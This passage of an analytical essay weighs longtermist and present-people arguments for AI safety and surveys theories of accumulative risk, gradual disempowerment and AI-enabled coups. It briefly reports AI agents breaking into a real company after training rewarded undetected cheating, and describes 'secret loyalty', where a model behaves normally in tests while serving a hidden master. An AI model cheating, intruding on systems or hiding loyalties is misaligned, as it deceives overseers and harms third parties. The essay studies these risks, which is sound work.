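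Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since worked out an argument of this kind. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine would extend that to 1,400, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

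(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 percent. If the technology adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. In a more realistic model, Bostrom lets the danger fall as safety research advances, while about 170,000 people a day die during the wait. The best delay is then usually less than ten years. By contrast, he showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

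The result depends on how willing people are to risk their lives. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, they should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If it loses value faster, as he thinks likely for people who already consume a lot, the limit falls to 2 percent or less. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 percent.

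Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent". Bostrom argues from the standpoint of existing people, but his preface warns that a fuller assessment would include other factors. At a 97 percent risk, for instance, life expectancy rises only because of a 3 percent chance of an enormously long life. Most people would refuse that bet, and many also care what happens to their children. Without longtermism, there is still a good argument for spending money on safety, but one of the main arguments for a pause of several decades no longer applies.

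### Who supplies the probabilities

If the case for AI safety leaves out the trillions of people who might live in the future, it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety work reduces that likelihood. Shulman and Thornley use figures from Ord, a prominent longtermist, and their own employers were central to the movement. If a community attracts people who already find the danger plausible, its estimates may be too high. The field's history would then matter to the argument, because some of the premises rely on estimates from people who joined the field in this way.

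Longtermists are not the only source of estimates of existential risk. Jones relies on a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley concede that answers to an earlier survey of this kind varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Researchers who design neural networks also have no special training in predicting what societies will do with them.

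For a government, the estimates could be much too high without changing the conclusion. Ord's 10 percent per century is about 1 percent per decade. The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package would pay for itself by removing 0.15 percent of that risk. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, the work would have to remove 15 percent of it, which is ambitious but conceivable. If it were a thousand times lower, the spending would not pay for itself even if the work removed all of the risk.

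Estimates of how well the work succeeds come from a narrower group. Lifland's $375 figure relies on an old guess by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1 percent. He distrusts the much higher estimates he has heard from people in the field, partly because believing in their work helps them keep doing it. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past catastrophes.

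Incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy, but people interpret them differently. Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long disputed predictions of environmental apocalypse, attributes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to impossible tasks, a badly secured test environment, training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. On this account, the attack is evidence of poor engineering but is weak evidence about extinction. That is a fair limit on what one can infer, but the agents did break into a real company, and a more capable system might exploit the same mistakes more easily.

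### Four positions

Because the two questions are separate, people hold all four combinations of answers:

- **Longtermism and priority for AI safety.** MacAskill accepts both. In his reply to Alexander, he wrote that he attributes most existential risk to AI.
- **Priority for AI safety without longtermism.** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, comes close. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he has "very mixed feelings" about counting people who might never exist, but thinks the risk from AI is big and neglected enough to deserve attention anyway. He is less convinced that people should work on such risks if they are very small.
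- **Longtermism without priority for AI safety.** Magnus Vinding, whom Shulman and Thornley cite as a longtermist more concerned with preventing future suffering than with ensuring that future people exist, argued in 2018 that altruists should perhaps not prioritise AI. Longtermists can also save money for later generations or improve political institutions, two options that *A case against strong longtermism* lists.
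- **Neither.** Timnit Gebru rejects longtermism as part of the TESCREAL bundle and considers talk of hypothetical autonomous machines a distraction.

One can also reject expected-value calculations and still accept longtermism. Floris (2026) argues from rights. He thinks the rights of distant future people are weaker than those of people alive now, but that respecting them should still be a key moral priority.

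### What remains of the fairness and power critique

Several objections to longtermism do not apply if safety advocates count only people alive today. Émile Torres describes a president who considers killing everyone in Germany to stop one lunatic. If only the living count, the killing would save 8,200 lives on average instead of ten billion, and about 80 million people would die. The objection to the passage in Nick Beckstead's thesis about saving lives in rich countries also does not apply, because that passage depends on very long-term effects. The complaint that existential risk includes a failure to reach "technological maturity" and the link to eugenics are irrelevant to such a calculation too.

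The contractualist objection still applies, because it was already based on comparing a child at risk of malaria with a living person at risk from AI. Cost-benefit analysis also raises a new fairness problem. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American lives, at $7 million or more each, while a donor can save a child in a poor country for $4,000. They agree that foreign lives matter morally. Including those lives would strengthen their case for the package, but it would also strengthen the case for spending the money on saving children in poor countries instead.

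Objections about power hardly change if the case for AI safety doesn't rely on longtermism. A company can use a safety law to protect its market position whether the law's supporters care about this century or the next million years. Breakthrough Journal asks whose will an AI system should follow, and complains that fear of extinction takes time and attention away from how people will misuse AI. These points don't depend on longtermism, and neither do the accountability claim or the worry about laboratories paying their outside evaluators.

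Dropping longtermism strengthens two of the critics' arguments. Longtermists can answer demands for a public vote by pointing out that the unborn would have no say. If only the living count, that answer no longer works, and a few experts have less excuse for deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

Without longtermism, it is also harder to dismiss Meredith Whittaker's question of why a danger must threaten everyone before it counts as existential. For a longtermist, a disaster that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills 90 percent and allows a recovery. If only the deaths of people alive today count, it is about 11 percent worse, and a one-in-8,200 chance of extinction equals the certain loss of a million people in expected deaths. A safety researcher who argues on this basis has to compare the risk of extinction with deaths from war, bad medical advice or dangerous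 work, and can't put it first merely because it is extinction.

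## How safety researchers have taken up power and inequality

Researchers with ties to AI safety began looking for a way to discuss and compare the risk of extinction and harms such as wrongful arrests and dangerous work several years before the open letters of 2023. Others have since gone further and described inequality and concentrated power as possible causes of catastrophe.

### Looking for common ground

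In a 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Critch and Krueger cite the comment for the point that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems. For instance, a method that explains a model's decisions could help both a rejected job applicant and an engineer who suspects the model of deceiving its users.

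The labels "near-term" and "long-term" were themselves part of the problem, as Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They replaced them with four questions about a piece of research:

- **Capabilities:** does it concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are those effects well understood or speculative?
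- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or mainly the largest?

Each answer lies on a scale, and someone can be at the low end of one scale and the high end of another. Hiring software is a current technology, but if it kept one group out of well-paid work for a generation, that group's children would inherit less. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by current algorithms could make inequality permanent. The old labels made this question easy to miss because it concerns the long-term effects of present technology.

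The labels also led people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Nick Bostrom's warnings partly because a survey showed that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Asking clearer questions can expose such a disagreement but cannot settle it, since a researcher who believes the worst-off come first will still choose to work on fairness.

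In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) looked for a way for the two sides to cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Countries with very different philosophies endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the parties are unlikely to resolve their deeper dispute in time.

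Stix and Maas suggest four areas for joint work: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape how people think and behave. A campaigner who opposes such tools because of surveillance today could support the same law as one who worries that a future regime could use them to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also list regulatory capture as a topic both communities should want to study. Two years later, critics accused safety advocates of promoting it.

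Their historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few selected cases. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 reduced a complicated field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who united against missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them, though the treaty also suited both superpowers.

Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, or amount only to vague principles. Another difficulty is that groups who agree on a policy can campaign for it together only if each can tolerate the other's public reasons for supporting it. In the dispute over the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors attacked the letter's reasoning even though they supported some of its proposals.

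Roytburg and Miller found that specialists in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together, and they propose shared research programmes and venues. They point out that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to understand opaque models.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for common ground in what safety researchers publish. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on unusual images. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work that made aircraft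 and medicines safer. They warn that equating AI safety with preventing extinction may exclude researchers who approach safety differently and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures.

Their search partly determined this result. It selected papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many on robustness. As they acknowledge, it also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their eight types of risk don't include discrimination, labour or concentrated power. Their broader idea of safety clearly includes engineers who doubt that AI will cause extinction, but it does less to include people who object to how companies use a reliable system.

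### Small harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, connects social harms to extinction more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most accounts describe what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which, for example, a superintelligence with the wrong goal suddenly takes over. She adds an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock. It develops in four steps:

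1. Different AI systems cause separate, limited disruptions, such as disinformation, data theft and job losses.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces.
3. They reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until some event pushes it past the point of recovery.

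Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and people cannot tell real news from fabrications. An AI-enabled cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

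If she is right, people who work on disinformation or surveillance are already helping to prevent an existential catastrophe. Her view challenges Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 statement to CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

The last step is the hardest to defend, because many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped countries share research and vaccines, and most economies recovered. Her scenario makes a severe global crisis plausible, but gives less reason to think the damage would be permanent. She does not estimate the scenario's probability, and notes that researchers still have to build and validate models of how such feedback works.

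The theory also treats present harms as important mainly because of what they might lead to. Kasirzadeh says not every social risk has existential implications. A wrongful arrest that affects one man and his family adds almost nothing to the danger of collapse, so the theory gives little reason to prevent it. Meredith Whittaker has complained that harm to less privileged people seems to matter only once it threatens everyone, and her complaint could apply here too.

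### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden shock nor a machine that plots against people. David Krueger, one of its co-authors, had already listed the economic displacement of humans as a hazardous social condition in his 2020 agenda with Andrew Critch.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but these institutions also depend on human work, and the researchers think this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has relied on human work.

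In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept people in charge could lose to faster rivals. People who expected AI to take over their work would also invest less in their skills, which would make them easier to replace.

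Governments depend on people for taxes. If workers supply $80 of every $100 in revenue, a policy that puts a tenth of them out of work costs the government $8. If AI companies pay most of the tax and workers supply only $5, the same policy costs 50 cents. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Governments also need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or decline to defend a hated ruler. AI systems that watched the population and operated weapons would remove much of that restraint.

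These changes would reinforce one another. People might ask the state to protect their incomes, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In a milder outcome, people would live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces. In a worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent this, because aligned systems would still let employers replace workers and governments automate their police. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a version in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and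 in meeting people's basic needs.

Norway is a problem for a strict version of this theory. It earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. Norway still needs its citizens' work, so it is only a partial test, but it suggests that laws and habits established early can survive a change in how the state is funded.

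In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, draws on sociology and the history of technology to criticise both theories more broadly. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, treat technological change as if it mostly drove itself, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back.

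Expectations alone can change events, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. The calls for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon's resignation may be a small example of expectations affecting what companies say, though not yet what they do.

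The two papers discuss opposition more than Jedlička suggests. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop also includes resistance. But neither paper gives resistance much chance of success, although unions, courts and voters have changed how earlier technologies developed. If Jedlička is right, organisations that help people oppose harmful uses of AI also make catastrophe less likely, so a safety donor would have a reason to support a union of data workers.

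### Replacing the people who could refuse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that nobody has to plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. A leader who wants to overturn a constitution now needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse, delay or warn the press. Sufficiently capable AI could do the same work and always obey.

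A plot that needs fewer people is much less likely to be stopped by someone refusing. If a plot requires 20 officials and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 percent. Real officials influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers:

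- **Personal loyalty:** a head of state, general or company chief could deploy AI systems that obey that person rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving a hidden master. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group could keep to itself the best AI for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

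The first danger arises partly from a usual aim of alignment, which is to make models obey their users. A model that resists its user may be out of control, but one that always obeys would also help its user carry out a coup. The report therefore recommends that developers and governments prohibit AI from assisting coups, examine models for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to powerful systems. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the report bases its argument on how past coups worked and on forecasts of what AI will do.

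AI companies have adopted some rules of this sort. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In January 2026 Anthropic published a more detailed constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely bans help with only the most extreme seizures of control and leaves lesser cases to Claude's judgement.

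Such a rule could stop an employee who asks a model for help with a plot. It offers less protection against the company's leaders, who control training and can rewrite the constitution. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but allows exceptions for some specialised ones, and an army is likely to want a specialised model.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government banned the company from Pentagon work. A private company can therefore resist a government, at least for a time, but the public then depends on that company's willingness to lose a customer. The government can also look for a less restrictive supplier.

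### Whether the future danger includes the present one

Critics of AI safety have long worried about surveillance, job losses and control by a few companies, so they would recognise much of this. But they usually have in mind less dramatic uses of power than overthrowing a government, such as an employer using software to underpay its staff or a company parting with a researcher over a paper it dislikes. The table shows how far some examples would count as part of the danger under each of the three theories.

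| Example | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects qualified women | Only if many such harms weaken society | Barely | No |
| Three companies supply nearly all advanced AI | Yes, if this destabilises the economy | Yes, if people lose influence over them | Yes, if one leader gains exclusive access |
| A government replaces most police with AI | Yes, as a threat to rights and trust | Yes | Yes |

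Kulveit and colleagues say that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they explicitly leave aside whether those institutions are just. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about the future, but the critics' complaint is about justice. For example, the economy already depends on data workers who label violent images for low pay, but it does not serve them well.

Slavery is a harder case for the theory, because plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people's labour and still treated them with extreme cruelty. Being needed protects people only if they can organise, leave or refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this correction, because automation would weaken those powers too. Their theory would then apply more clearly to the present, since the treatment of workers who already lack bargaining power would show what many others could expect.

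Concern about an extreme seizure of power only partly covers ordinary corporate power. Suppose five equally strong AI companies prevented one another from taking over the state. That might satisfy someone who worried only about coups, but it would not change data workers' pay. Raising that pay, in turn, would do little to restrain a president with an army of obedient machines.

The two concerns overlap most where power held today would make a future seizure of power easier. A company that already controls computing capacity, government contracts and a large lobbying operation would need fewer steps to take political control. Someone who fears coups therefore has a reason to support competition law and limits on lobbying now, even if they give no special weight to the workers these measures might help.

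### What safety researchers could do, and the costs

Evaluators could report harm by group as well as on average. If a medical chatbot fails 5.5 percent of the people in a group, an evaluator needs to test it with 53 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Testing 20 groups this way would require 1,060 people, and measuring each failure rate accurately would take many more. The evaluator would also need sensitive information about race, health or income. With 20 comparisons at the usual threshold for significance, about one would appear significant by chance even if all groups fared equally. Evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the most important groups in advance, with help from people who belong to them, but they might overlook a group.

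Safety donors could pay for independent criticism through multi-year grants that give them no say over the conclusions, though they would sometimes be funding attacks on their own work. Critics who accepted the money might lose some of their allies' trust. Technology fortunes already support some work that spans the two fields. For example, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funded Kasirzadeh's part of the 2025 review. A fund that pooled money from safety donors and foundations such as Ford would make recipients less dependent on either, but its organisers would have to agree on who chooses the grants.

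Disclosing ties to AI companies is much easier. Stix and Maas disclosed their employers and roles in footnotes, including Stix's work coordinating a European Commission expert group on AI. Researchers could also disclose company shares, consulting fees and special access to models. But readers may dismiss sound work because of a minor connection, and many people in the field have one. Disclosure also doesn't make researchers less dependent on the companies.

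Including affected people in decisions about acceptable risk would change more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists 19 civil-society reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. It also lists 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no trade union. The informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Maas, as well as Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the earlier report's technical view of safety. Critics can comment as reviewers, but the writers can reject their comments.

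Helping to set a threshold would give affected people more power than reviewing a draft. California's SB 53 counts only the deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident towards its threshold for a catastrophe. A panel of patients, workers and other citizens might decide to add up many smaller incidents instead. Such a panel would take time and money, and its members might need to see confidential security information. They might also accept a risk that specialists consider reckless, but the panel would have little purpose if specialists could overrule it whenever they disagreed.

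Safety groups could also support laws that serve both communities. A public register of serious incidents could cover discrimination as well as models that escape their developers' control. Whistleblower protections would help employees who find racial bias or a hidden loyalty in a model.

A broader law attracts more opponents, though. A company that would accept a duty to report biological dangers might fight the same duty for hiring software, as employers fought Colorado's law. Legislators could then remove the fairness provisions to save the rest. A coalition would last longer if its members agreed beforehand which provisions they would not give up, but they might then get no law.

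### Where the aims conflict

People within both communities disagree about open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model for bias, adapt it to a language the company neglects and use it without paying a dominant supplier. They can also remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. Safety researchers who fear bioterrorism therefore have a reason to keep a model closed. The worry about coups complicates this usual safety position, because wide access weakens the advantage of a small group that would otherwise have the best AI to itself.

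Giving several universities, courts and public auditors access to closed models would be a compromise that reduces the danger of exclusive control without giving the weights to everyone. Small companies and community groups without access would still depend on the developer, so this addresses coups better than everyday corporate power. There is a strong case for restricting a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, but much less reason to restrict one that sorts job applications. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's emphasis on resilience is useful because better defences would make it safer to publish more models.

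Oversight raises a similar conflict. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and many separate bodies to watch for harms that accumulate. She thinks governments can combine the two. But a central authority that could inspect every data centre and stop any model would be useful to someone planning a coup. Dividing its powers among an agency, the courts and the legislature would make them harder to abuse but would also slow its response in an emergency.

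Human discretion can also bring fairness into conflict with protection from tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve the restraint that comes from police and soldiers who can refuse orders. But discretion also lets an officer stop Black drivers more often than white ones. A speed camera applies the same limit to every car, but it would also enforce an unjust law. A government could keep human officers for arrests and the use of force, and publish their records broken down by group so that others could detect unequal treatment. That would cost more than automating the police, and it would work only if someone outside the force could act on the records.
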